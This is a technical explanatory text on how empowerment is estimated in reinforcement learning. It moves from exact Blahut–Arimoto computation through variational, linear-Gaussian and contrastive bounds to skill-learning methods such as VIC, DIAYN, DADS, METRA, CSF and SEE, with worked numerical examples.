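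The algorithm requires a lot of computation because each round goes through every combination of action sequence and final state, and a map of empowerment repeats this for every starting state. For N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the total as order N^K·S². In a room of 20 by 20 cells with five actions and a horizon of five, that is 3,125 × 400², or 500 million operations. Extending the horizon to ten steps multiplies this by 3,125. Adding one movable box raises the number of states from 400 to about 160,000 and multiplies the number of operations by about 159,000. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ states. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities p(s′|a,s), which an agent in a new environment doesn't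 have.

Jung and colleagues removed some of these restrictions. They learned the transition probabilities from experience with Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a prediction along with its uncertainty. They also replaced the sum over final states with random samples, which let the method handle continuous states. But they still had to list the action sequences, and the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 3,125 sequences and 100 samples for each, one round requires computing nearly a billion terms. They typically kept to horizons of three or five steps.

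### Deriving the bound

David Barber and Felix Agakov published a way around the enumeration in 2003, for mutual information in general. It starts from the uncertainty about the action sequence, before and after one sees the outcome:

I(a;s′|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s′,s)

The entropy H(a|s) = −E[log ω(a|s)] is easy to compute because the agent draws the sequence itself and knows ω. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that in many other applications the corresponding entropy is unknown, so the bound cannot be evaluated.

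The other entropy is −E[log p(a|s′,s)], and it contains the posterior, which takes a sum over all sequences. So introduce a decoder q(a|s′,s), which can be any distribution that is easy to evaluate, and multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

E[log p(a|s′,s)] = E[log q(a|s′,s)] + E[log ( p(a|s′,s) / q(a|s′,s) )]

For a fixed outcome s′, the average of the last logarithm is the KL divergence from the posterior to the decoder. Substituting into the first line gives an exact identity:

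I(a;s′|s) = H(a|s) + E[log q(a|s′,s)] + E[ D( p(a|s′,s) ‖ q(a|s′,s) ) ]

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only lower the total:

I(a;s′|s) ≥ H(a|s) + E[log q(a|s′,s)]

The right-hand side is the Barber–Agakov bound. The gap between it and the true mutual information is the dropped term, the KL divergence between posterior and decoder, averaged over the outcomes that occur. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) derive the bound this way in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*. They conclude that, because the true mutual information does not depend on the decoder, any change to the decoder that raises the bound narrows the gap by the same amount.

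Suppose an agent chooses evenly among four actions with four distinct outcomes. The true mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose too that, for each outcome, the decoder gives the right action a probability of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 among the wrong ones. The bound is then

2 + log₂ 0.7 = 2 − 0.51 ≈ 1.49 bits

The bound doesn't depend on how the decoder divides the 0.3. The decoder's best guess is always right, but the bound is still half a bit below the mutual information because the decoder is less certain than the outcome justifies. A decoder that ignores the outcome and assigns 0.25 to every action gives a bound of 0. One that assigns only 0.1 to the right action gives −1.32 bits, so the bound can be negative even though mutual information can't.

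An overconfident decoder also loosens the bound. In the two-button device described earlier, each button produces the wrong colour 10% of the time, and the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns probability 0.9 to the more likely button matches the posterior, so its bound equals the true value. A decoder that assigns 0.99 gives a bound of only 0.32 bits, because in the 10% of cases where it is wrong, it has assigned just 0.01 to the correct button, which lowers the bound sharply.

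When the environment's probabilities are available, the same decoder also yields an upper bound. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) presents both bounds. The upper bound exceeds the true mutual information by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from decoder to posterior. For the overconfident decoder, the true value of 0.53 bits lies between the lower bound of 0.32 and the upper bound of 0.63. In the four-action example, the upper bound is infinite because the decoder gives some probability to actions that could not have produced the outcome.

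Empowerment is also a maximum over sources, so an estimate can fall short in two ways. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* states that the bound is at most the mutual information for the current source, which is at most the empowerment of the state. Maximizing the bound over both the decoder q and the source ω closes both gaps. Blahut–Arimoto does this by alternating between finding the best possible decoder for the current source and the best source for the current decoder. Variational methods keep the same objective but replace these exact updates with gradient steps on neural networks.

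An agent can estimate the bound from samples alone because, as Mohamed and Rezende stress, the transition probability appears only as a weight in the average. The agent can act, observe the outcome and average log q over its experience without knowing how probable the outcome was. However, the lower bound is guaranteed only for the exact average. An estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true mutual information, particularly if the decoder was trained on the same sample.

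### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

Mohamed and Rezende used the bound to estimate empowerment directly from images. A convolutional network condensed each image into a short vector that served as the state. Using these vectors as input, they trained a decoder, a source and a function that returned the empowerment of a state.

The decoder learns by *maximum likelihood* from the starting states, action sequences and final states in the agent's past experience. Training raises the log probability that the decoder gives to the sequence the agent actually took. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it raises E[log q] in the bound. The decoder outputs a distribution for the first action, then one for each later action given the one before it, so it needs only five short distributions instead of a list of all 3,125 five-step sequences.

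Finding the source takes more care. With continuous actions, the maximum may not exist. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple case, in which the outcome is the action plus some noise. An agent that spreads its actions over a wider and wider range transmits more and more information, without limit. Mohamed and Rezende therefore put a cap on the entropy of the source, which changes the objective to

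E[ −(1/β) ln ω(a|s) + ln q(a|s′,s) ]

The cap determines β, the *inverse temperature*. For a given decoder, the best source and the value it achieves are

ω(a|s) = exp( β u(s,a) ) / Z(s),  estimate = (1/β) ln Z(s)

where u(s,a) is the average of ln q(a|s′,s) over the outcomes of a. At β = 1 this is the second Blahut–Arimoto update. A larger β concentrates the source on the sequences that are easiest to decode.

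For discrete actions, the estimate is also guaranteed to be a lower bound only when the temperature β is at least 1. If the decoder perfectly identifies each of four actions, u is 0 for each, Z is 4 and the estimate is 2/β bits. The capacity is 2 bits, so the estimate is correct at β = 1, too low at β = 2 (1 bit) and too high at β = 0.5 (4 bits).

Z(s) is itself a sum over all sequences, so computing it would bring the enumeration back. Mohamed and Rezende avoid this by training a normalized distribution h(a|s), which stands in for the source, and a single number per state, ψ(s), so that

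β ln q(a|s′,s) ≈ ln h(a|s) + ψ(s)

Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. Since h already sums to 1, ψ(s) has to approximate ln Z(s), and ψ(s)/β is the empowerment estimate. After training, computing this estimate for any state takes one pass through a network. But the regression can err in either direction, so the estimate may lie above the bound it approximates and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on empowerment.

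The agent then moves greedily towards the next state with the highest estimate. This rule requires a way to predict the next state, although computing the estimate requires no model of the environment. Mohamed and Rezende mention other options, such as ordinary reinforcement learning with the estimate as the reward. The agent could also sample its actions from the source distribution, though they warn that its behaviour would vary a lot.

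The computation needed for the source and decoder grows linearly with the number of actions, N, and with the horizon, and quadratically with the size of the hidden layers. This scaling is the main advance over Blahut–Arimoto, which needs N times as much computation each time the horizon is extended by one step.

### The test against exact values

Mohamed and Rezende tested the method in worlds small enough to compute empowerment exactly with Blahut–Arimoto. These were rooms without moving objects, with at most 400 states, five actions and a horizon of five. The exact calculation used the list of states, while the variational one used only images of 20 by 20 pixels. The two methods produced matching maps of empowerment in all three layouts. Empowerment peaked in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near both doors of a two-room world. In the two-room world,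 the correlation between exact and estimated values was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90.

Those two figures look inconsistent, since a correlation of 1.00 means a straight line fits the points almost perfectly. The R² probably measures agreement with the exact values rather than with a fitted line. If so, the estimates were off by a constant offset or scale factor but ranked the states correctly. For a greedy agent, only the ranking matters. The error matters more when someone adds empowerment to another reward or interprets the estimate as a number of bits.

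The test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are on larger problems, where no exact value is available for comparison. Mohamed and Rezende also ran experiments in worlds with lava and predators, but there they judged the estimates by whether the agent's behaviour made sense.

### Predicting the outcome instead

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also start from the uncertainty about the outcome, I = H(s′|s) − H(s′|a,s), and learn to predict outcomes from actions. With a learned predictor q(s′|a,s), the same argument as before gives

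I(a;s′|s) ≥ E[ log q(s′|a,s) − log p(s′|s) ]

The gap is now the average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of outcomes for each sequence. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe both directions and note that a skill-learning method uses an approximation of this one.

The estimate has to be an approximation because it depends on p(s′|s), the probability of an outcome when the agent's actions are unknown. This term depends on the environment and on every action sequence at once, whereas the matching term in the decoder version was the probability of the agent's own choice, which the agent knows. Replacing p(s′|s) with a second learned model raises the estimate, and Poole and colleagues show that the result is an upper bound if the predictor is exact. In the earlier example of four actions with four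 outcomes, suppose the predictor is perfect but the second model gives the four equally likely outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimate is then 2.62 bits, while the true value is 2. If the predictor is also imperfect, its error lowers the estimate, so the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

Learning p(s′|s) is also hard. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares it with inferring the action for an agent in the middle of a small grid. Only one action explains a move between two given cells, so the action is easy to infer, but the next cell could be any of four. A model that describes the future with a single bell curve centres it between those four cells, where the agent will not be.

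### Estimates that rely on a model

A model of the environment makes other calculations possible. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, assumed that the next state follows a Gaussian distribution for each action. They passed the mean and variance of the actions through the network that models the dynamics to get a Gaussian approximation to p(s′|s), then used the standard formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians. This method is fast but doesn't give a lower bound. By the argument of Poole and colleagues, if the model of the dynamics is right, replacing p(s′|s) with an approximation can only raise the estimate for a given source.

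The 2017 method of Karl and colleagues returns to the decoder bound. It requires a *differentiable* model, meaning that one can compute how a small change in the action would change the next state. During training, a policy generates a path inside the model. At each state along the path, the source draws one action, the model produces a next state, and the method records log q − log ω. The method then backpropagates gradients through the model to the decoder, the source and the policy together.

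According to Karl and colleagues, this removes the need for a cap on entropy. Without a model, they argue, improving the source only means making it as random as possible. With a model, the source is also penalized for actions that the decoder cannot tell apart. When they had no equations for the dynamics, they learned a model from recorded observations and controls. The bound then holds for the learned model, so if that model overstates what the actions can do, the estimate can exceed the agent's empowerment in the real environment.

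They also replaced the information between a five-step sequence and its result with a sum of one-step values along the path, and found results similar to five-step empowerment on a pendulum and ten-step empowerment on a ball in a box. Leibfried and colleagues also build on one-step values. They place a Blahut–Arimoto calculation inside each step of value iteration, a standard method for computing long-run reward, and prove that the result converges to a unique value for every state.

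Sums of one-step values can miss influence that depends on a combination of actions, though. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent presses 0 or 1 twice. The screen shows 0 after the first press, and after the second it shows 1 if the two presses differed and 0 if they matched. If the presses are random and the agent sees only the screen, neither press alone gives any information about what the screen will show, so both one-step values are 0. The two presses together determine the final screen, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

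### The linear-Gaussian channel

For one kind of continuous system there is a formula for the capacity. Suppose the final state is a linear function of the action sequence plus Gaussian noise:

s′ = G(s)·a + noise

The matrix G(s) says how strongly each component of the action sequence moves each component of the final state. A standard decomposition of G(s) splits it into independent directions, each with its own gain σᵢ. With noise of variance 1, and with pᵢ as the *power* (the variance of the actions) that the agent spends on direction i, the capacity is

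E(s) = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² pᵢ), subject to Σ pᵢ ≤ P

The power budget P keeps the answer finite. The best allocation is pᵢ = max(L − 1/σᵢ², 0), with the level L chosen so that the powers add up to P. Engineers call this *water-filling* because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the strongest directions are deepest.

For example, two directions with gains of 2 and 1 have floors at 1/4 and 1. A budget of 2 raises the water level to 1.625, which gives the strong direction 1.375 and the weak one 0.625. The capacity is then 1.70 bits, compared with 1.66 for an even split. With a budget of only 0.5, the water level stays below the higher floor, so the weak direction gets nothing and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

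Real systems are rarely linear, so the standard controller uses a linear approximation around its plan of doing nothing. Chung and colleagues call this reasonable when the controls are small enough. The designer often has to add the noise as well, because a deterministic system with continuous actions has infinite capacity, since the agent could encode any amount of information in the decimals of its actions. For a single real-valued outcome with small added noise, *C-STEP* (2026) shows that changing the amount of noise shifts the score by the same constant in every state. The designer's choice of noise therefore affects the number of bits but not the ranking of states.

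Salge, Glackin and Polani used the linear channel in 2013 with known dynamics, and Zhao and colleagues later learned it from data. They train networks to encode observations and action sequences so that the encoded outcome is as close as possible to a matrix times the encoded actions. Another network outputs that matrix for each state, and water-filling then computes the channel's capacity. The method doesn't require training a decoder or source, and it reached a 64-step horizon on a simulated one-legged hopper.

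Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, in contrast to the variational bounds. This holds at most for the channel they fit. The real system may not behave linearly even in the learned code, so the estimate can be too high or too low. The estimate also depends on the scale of the code. Doubling every gain while the noise stays the same adds as much as 1 bit per direction without changing what the agent can do.

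Zhao and colleagues compared their estimates with those of earlier methods. For a ball in a box, every method produced the right map, high in the middle and low near the walls. For a pendulum, only their map and that of Karl and colleagues resembled the reference map. When the input was images of the pendulum, Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. Zhao and colleagues' estimates also varied less across ten training runs. These results are evidence that the 2015 result in small rooms does not carry over to every system. The comparison somewhat favours the linear method, because the reference map comes from a linear-Gaussian formula for three time steps.

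### Contrastive estimates

Another group of methods trains a network to tell real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones. The more accurately the network can do this, the more information the actions carry about the outcomes. *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (2018) applies one of these methods, called MINE, to empowerment and uses a learned model of the environment to generate the mismatched outcomes. Although MINE starts from a lower bound, Poole and colleagues show that its estimates from finite samples are neither lower nor upper bounds. InfoNCE, another contrastive method, does give a lower bound, but one that can never exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares. With 256 pairs, the bound is at most 8 bits, however much control the agent has.

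Mismatched pairs must also come from the same starting state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that shuffling outcomes among different states measures how much the state and action together reveal about what follows. An agent would then get credit for outcomes that its starting state alone predicts.

| Method | What it needs | How it relates to true empowerment |
|---|---|---|
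| Blahut–Arimoto | Finite lists of sequences and states, known probabilities | Approaches it from below |
| Decoder bound | Samples and a known source | Guaranteed lower bound, if averaged exactly |
| Mohamed and Rezende's state value | Samples | Approximation, can err either way |
| Predicting outcomes, with a learned p(s′\|s) | Samples | Approximation, can err either way |
| Karl and colleagues (2017) | A differentiable model | Lower bound on one-step empowerment within the model |
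| Linear-Gaussian channel | A linear approximation, a noise level and a power budget | Exact for that channel, an approximation for the real system |
| MINE | Samples, real and mismatched | Approximation, can err either way |
| InfoNCE | Samples, real and mismatched | Guaranteed lower bound on average, with a ceiling |

### What followed

Most of these estimators date from 2012 to 2020, and the linear-Gaussian one is still in regular use for simulated physical systems. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies water-filling to agents whose objectives each cover only part of the future state, by adding a matrix that selects that part. Chung and colleagues' predictive controller also uses water-filling.

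Researchers working with images and complex bodies have mostly maximized effective empowerment instead. According to Ji and colleagues, variational and contrastive bounds have scaled well there, but only for effective empowerment. The team knows of no earlier work that maximized potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous settings. Mohamed and Rezende did estimate potential empowerment from images, and Karl and colleagues estimated it from the 24 sensor readings of a simulated biped, so whether the team's claim holds depends on what counts as scale. Neither method became the standard way to train large agents.

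One reason is that decoding action sequences suits fixed plans. If the source reacts to what it observes, the probability of a particular sequence depends on everything the agent might have seen along the way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes this probability as intractable in all but the simplest cases, and the entropy term of the bound can't be computed without it. Drawing a label at the start and then letting a policy react avoids the problem, because the label's probability is known in advance. The decoder then has to recover only the label from the outcome, and the derivation stays the same.

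## Learning skills as a way to estimate empowerment

When a skill label replaces the action sequence as the channel's input, the variational bound keeps its form, but the number of inputs no longer depends on the horizon. A set of thirty skills needs thirty labels, however long each skill runs. The channel also becomes trainable because, unlike an action sequence, a label has no effect until training attaches a policy to it. Poor skills therefore give a low estimate of empowerment, and most of the work since 2016 has gone into learning better ones.

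### The reward for one episode

Let s₀ be the state where a skill starts, s_f the state where it ends, and p(z) the probability of drawing label z. Since the entropy of the label is the average of −log p(z), the Barber–Agakov bound becomes a single average:

I(Z; S_f | s₀) ≥ E[ log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z) ]

Each episode gives one sample of the quantity in brackets, which Gregor and colleagues use as the reward in Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC). The agent draws a label, follows the policy for that label until the skill ends, and computes the reward. It then shifts the decoder towards the label it drew, the policy towards higher reward, and p(z) towards labels that earned high rewards. The next episode starts where this one ended. The bound rises when the policy earns more reward with the decoder fixed, or when the decoder improves with the policy fixed.

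The first test was a small grid world with thirty equally likely skill labels. After each step, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction with probability 0.2. Skills ended with probability 0.05 per step, so they lasted about 20 steps on average. Since p(z) is 1/30, the reward is log₂ 30 + log₂ q, where q is the probability the decoder assigns to the right label. The reward is log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits if the decoder is certain of the right label, 3.9 bits if q is 1/2, zero if the decoder has learned nothing (q = 1/30), and −1.7 bits if q is 1%.

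The average reward indicates how many distinct destinations the skills reach. If the thirty skills shared fifteen destinations, two skills to each, the average reward would be at most 3.9 bits (log₂ 15), even with a perfect decoder. After training, the thirty skills led to different small areas of the grid, despite the random pushes.

With thirty labels, the average reward can never exceed 4.9 bits, however large the grid is. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, points out that the right number of labels is hard to choose in advance because it depends on properties of the environment that may be unknown, such as the number of states. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *IR-VIC*, prove another upper limit. The information that the final state carries about the label cannot exceed the information that the label carries about the actions, given the state, summed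 over the episode. So a label that barely affects the agent's actions cannot have much effect on where the agent ends up.

Gregor and colleagues also trained a running prediction of the reward from each starting state, to make the policy updates less noisy. The expected reward equals the bound, so this prediction is an estimate of the state's empowerment. They suggested that an agent could use it to seek out states with many options, but none of their experiments trained an agent to do so.

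VIC worked with a linear model and a few labels but failed with neural networks, perhaps because the reward keeps changing while the decoder learns. Gregor and colleagues got it to work by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the decoder with the policy fixed. The reward also discouraged exploration. In a newly discovered state, the decoder has not yet learned which label leads there, so it probably guesses wrong and the agent earns little, even if the state could support an additional skill.

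Their second algorithm doesn't use labels. One policy acts, and a second network, which also receives the final observation, infers each action. The reward is the log ratio of the probabilities that the two networks assign to each action, summed over the steps. The second network can learn from any path, even a random one, which makes training easier. In a noise-free four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, this agent reached 8.7 bits, or about 400 distinguishable end points. In a 6 by 6 grid with three pushable blocks, it reached 10.2 bits, or about 1,200 outcomes. Later methods of this kind still kept the labels. Kwon shows that in random environments the label-free reward omits part of the mutual information between the path and the final state.

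### Every state along the way

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained skills on simulated robots with neural networks. Their method, DIAYN, asks every state the agent visits to reveal the label, not just the last one. The objective is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

where S is any state along the way and A is the action there. The right-hand form is the easier one to train on. The labels should be varied, each state should reveal the label, and each skill should otherwise act as randomly as possible. The agent receives a reward at every step,

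r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

plus a small bonus for random actions. Randomness pushes the skills apart, since a skill that acts at random near another skill's territory will stray into states where the decoder confuses the two. The bonus cannot dominate, however. By the inequality of Modhe and colleagues, a label must supply at least 3 bits to the actions over an episode if it is to leave 3 bits in the final state.

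DIAYN also fixes p(z) to be uniform. VIC's learned p(z) favours labels that already earn high rewards, so those skills get more practice and improve while the rest stagnate. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC soon sampled only a handful of its labels. With p(z) fixed, −log p(z) is a constant, but without it the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best by ending each episode as soon as possible.

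In a grid world with two skills and no bonus for randomness, one optimal solution is for each skill to wander evenly over its own half of the grid. Every state then identifies the skill, which gives 1 bit per step. Skills can also overlap for a while. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway, and the skills all learned to leave it because they could spread out in the room beyond.

Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop both ways and dive. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On several standard benchmarks, at least one skill solved the benchmark's task.

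Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can read the objective as the empowerment of a higher-level agent whose actions are whole skills. They trained such an agent, a controller that picks a skill every few steps. It learned to take the half-cheetah over hurdles and the ant through a series of waypoints. Standard algorithms without skills did poorly on both tasks.

### The next state, given the current one

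Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, wanted skills whose effects are easy to predict, so that a planner could combine them later. Their method, DADS, makes each change of state reveal the label:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z)

Here S′ is the state one step after S. The first term is large when the skills together produce many different changes, and the second is small when each skill's own changes are predictable. DADS learns to predict the outcome from the label instead of the label from the outcome. With a learned predictor q(s′|s,z), the reward is

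r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / ( (1/L) Σᵢ q(s′|s,zᵢ) ) ]

where z₁ to z_L are L labels drawn at random. The denominator approximates how probable the same change would be if nobody knew the label.

Suppose there are four skills, and the predictor gives the observed next state a probability of 0.97 under the current skill and 0.01 under each of the others. Averaging over all four skills gives a denominator of 0.25 and a reward of 1.96 bits, just under the 2-bit maximum for four skills. But if the denominator is estimated from four independent random draws, they miss the current skill 32% of the time. The denominator is then 0.01 and the reward is 6.6 bits, above the maximum. Drawing more skills makes such errors rare, but the reward remains an approximation to the bound.

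DADS produced steady gaits. The half-cheetah ran forwards and backwards but seldom flipped, because the landing after a flip was hard to predict. A simulated humanoid, which falls over easily, learned to walk stably in different directions. DADS also worked with continuous labels. When the label was a pair of continuous numbers, the ant's direction of travel changed smoothly with them, and its paths were more varied than with twenty separate labels.

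Since q(s′|s,z) predicts where each skill leads, a planner can chain skills to reach a goal without further training. On ant navigation, this approach beat a leading model-based method, even when that method had been trained on the test goal. Sharma and colleagues also found that a higher-level controller could combine DADS skills to reach goals but could not do so with DIAYN skills, because the paths under a single DIAYN skill varied too much. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported success with DIAYN on a different ant course, so how well DIAYN skills combine seems to depend on the task.

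### Distance in a learned representation

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, argued that mutual information was itself the problem. It measures whether skills differ, not by how much. Suppose an agent on an open plane can move one unit per step in any direction for 100 steps, and has eight skills, one for each main compass direction. In one version, each skill takes a single step and then stands still. In the other, each skill keeps walking. Their total rewards, without DIAYN's bonus for random actions, are:

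| Method | One step, then standing still | Walking for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| DIAYN | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| DADS | 3 bits | 300 bits |
| METRA | 1 | 100 |

VIC and DIAYN give the agent no extra reward for continuing to walk. DADS does, provided that its predictor applies each skill's usual behaviour to every state, but it does not reward distance. A hundred steps a tenth as long would also earn 300 bits if the predictions were accurate enough. METRA would give a reward of 10 for them, because the agent could have covered the same distance in 10 full steps.

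METRA replaces the KL divergence inside mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. It measures that distance in time, as the smallest number of steps between two states. After some simplification, the method learns a function φ that places every state at a point in an abstract space, and treats the label z as a direction in that space. It maximizes

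E[ Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z ], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart

The sum telescopes to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, the distance travelled in direction z by the final step T. The constraint prevents φ from placing two states farther apart than the minimum number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other.

Because temporal distance does not depend on how the agent perceives a state, the method also works from images. Park and colleagues compared it with eleven earlier methods, and only it learned varied ways of moving around for a simulated quadruped and a humanoid from 64×64-pixel camera images. They coloured the floor so that the agent could tell where it was. Methods that only explore had trouble even with the ant's 29 state variables, because the agent can keep trying new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

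One weakness of METRA is that distance in its abstract space is the same in both directions. If an agent can fall down a cliff in one step but needs a hundred to climb back, the top and bottom can be at most one unit apart. METRA also doesn't estimate empowerment, because its total of 100 is a distance and not the number of bits an agent can transmit.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, recovered the connection with mutual information. They noticed that METRA, as implemented, enforces its constraint only on average. In a long training run on the ant, the mean squared distance between successive points settled at 0.99, but individual distances varied widely. They then showed that the training of φ approximates a decoder bound, in which the decoder satisfies

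log q(z|s,s′) − log p(z) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z − log E_z′[ exp( (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′ ) ]

and z′ is a label drawn at random. Averaged over experience, the right-hand side is a lower bound on I(S,S′;Z), the information that a pair of successive states gives about the label. When they trained φ on this bound directly, METRA covered as much ground as before.

However, the policy's reward is only the first term, both in METRA and in Zheng and colleagues' own method. They call the second term "anti-exploration". Suppose labels are directions in a plane, and a change of state moves φ a distance d exactly in direction z. The first term is then d. With both terms, the reward is 1.1 bits for d = 1, 3.0 bits for d = 10 and 4.6 bits for d = 100, so it keeps rising with distance, but more and more slowly. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on the ant, the agent failed to discover skills when its reward included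 both terms.

Zheng and colleagues' method, *contrastive successor features* (CSF), trains φ on the bound and the policy on the first term. Since the reward is a dot product with z, a network can predict the discounted sum of future changes in φ as a vector, whose dot product with z gives the value of an action. On six simulated tasks, they found that CSF roughly matched METRA in the area covered and in later use of the skills. This supports the contrastive bound as a way to learn representations, but the policy's reward is still not measured in bits.

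### Why skills alone do not seek options

VIC, DIAYN and DADS train skills to maximise effective empowerment, and METRA and CSF maximise closely related objectives. Episodes usually start in nearly the same state, and the agent draws one skill label and follows that skill until the episode ends. The reward does not depend on what else the agent could do from the states it reaches.

An agent in a room with eight one-way chutes, each leading to a separate pit with no way out, could learn eight skills that each take it down a different chute. These skills have an effective empowerment of 3 bits, the most that eight skills allow. Once in a pit, the agent controls nothing, but this does not lower its reward. Potential empowerment is 3 bits in the room and 0 in each pit, so an agent rewarded for potential empowerment would stay out of the chutes.

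Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, found something similar when they reimplemented DIAYN with 50 skills. On the hopper, many skills balanced or hopped. On the half-cheetah, the skills held fixed poses that the decoder could still tell apart, including some with the robot flat on its back, where it could hardly move. Božić et al. blame DIAYN's departures from the original idea of empowerment, which are its uniform p(z) and its use of a single skill for the whole episode. They argue that if the agent had to start another skill from its back, the new skills would be hard to tell apart and would receive less reward.

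That argument explains why the incentive is missing, but chaining skills is not enough to create it. VIC already starts each skill where the last one ended, but it rewards a skill only for its own final state. A skill that left the robot on its back would still earn its full reward, and only the skills that followed would earn less. To discourage such skills, the agent needs a reward for being in a state from which many skills work.

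### Skills Estimate Empowerment

*Scaling Empowered Agents*, from October 2026, makes that reward possible by dividing each episode into two parts. Ji and colleagues call their algorithm SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". Its *skill policy* chooses actions based on the current state, the label z and the state s₀ where the skill began. Its *potential policy* moves the agent to high-scoring states and does not use labels.

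The link between them is the value of a skill at its own starting point:

V(s₀,z) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₖ γᵏ log( q(z|s₀,sₖ₊₁) / p(z) ) ]

where k counts steps from 0. This is the familiar log ratio, averaged over all later states with the discount factor γ giving less weight to distant ones. Averaging over labels gives a chain of inequalities:

average of V(s₀,z) over z ≤ E_eff(π,s₀) ≤ E_pot(s₀)

The first gap comes from an imperfect decoder and the second from imperfect skills. SEE uses the left-hand side to estimate potential empowerment and gives the potential policy this estimate as a reward at every step.

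Suppose four equally likely skills lead down four corridors from a junction, with γ = 0.99. The decoder assigns each skill equal probability until the agent enters a corridor, then assigns probability 1 to the correct skill. At the junction, the estimate is 2 bits. Twenty steps before the junction, the first twenty terms of the sum are zero, so the estimate is 2 × 0.99²⁰ = 1.64 bits. Sixty steps before it, the estimate is 1.09 bits. An agent rewarded with this estimate at every step learns to walk to the junction and wait there.

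SEE cannot first learn skills for every possible starting state and then search for the best one, because there are far too many states. Instead it trains both policies together, repeating five steps:

1. The potential policy runs for 100 steps from the beginning of the episode. The state it reaches becomes s₀. The agent then draws a label, uniformly from the surface of a sphere, and the skill policy follows that label for the rest of the episode. This second phase lasts 300 steps in the simulated robot tasks and up to 900 in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter.
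2. The decoder practises picking the true label out of a batch, given an earlier state and a later one. It scores each label by z·(φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)), the same form as in METRA and CSF, divided by a constant. Here s₊ is the later state, on average about 100 steps ahead in the robot tasks and 20 in Craftax-Classic.
3. The skill policy trains on a reward equal to this score minus λ times a correction, which compares the true label with 1,023 random ones.
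4. For each state, SEE draws eight new labels and averages the estimated values of the skills they would start there.
5. The potential policy trains on that average as its reward.

The weight λ balances exploration against measurement. The correction in the third step is CSF's anti-exploration term, which hinders skill learning, but without it the values do not estimate mutual information. Ji and colleagues keep λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raise it steadily to 1 over the next 50% and then hold it there. For the first 80% of training, the potential policy therefore follows a score that is not a lower bound on empowerment. Once λ is 1, the reward for a single step cannot exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

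The decoder also needs suitable training data. In Craftax-Classic, SEE copies the state where the potential policy stopped and starts new skills from the copy, so the starting state carries no information about the label. In the robot tasks, the decoder overfitted to those starting states, so by default SEE lets any state during a skill serve as the earlier state. The decoder can then learn from clues that were present before the change it is meant to explain. For example, the position of an ant halfway along a northward path already indicates its label. In principle, this loosens the estimate without making it too high, because the bound holds for any decoder as long as the agent draws the label afresh at s₀.

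Ji and colleagues make several other choices to keep the estimate tied to useful control. In the robot tasks, they add noise to the states on which the decoder trains, so that it cannot tell skills apart by minute differences. They also choose which variables the decoder receives. In Craftax-Classic, it receives the 12 entries of the player's inventory. In one ant task, it receives only the position of a ball, so the ant gains empowerment only through what it can do to the ball. Both policies still receive the full observation.

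SEE also relabels old experience to learn more from each robot episode. It treats an earlier state as the start of a skill and chooses the label that fits best in hindsight. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this biases training and makes some skills collapse into one another. Even so, the potential policy learned to approach objects that the skills then moved, and in Craftax-Classic it gathered materials and made tools.

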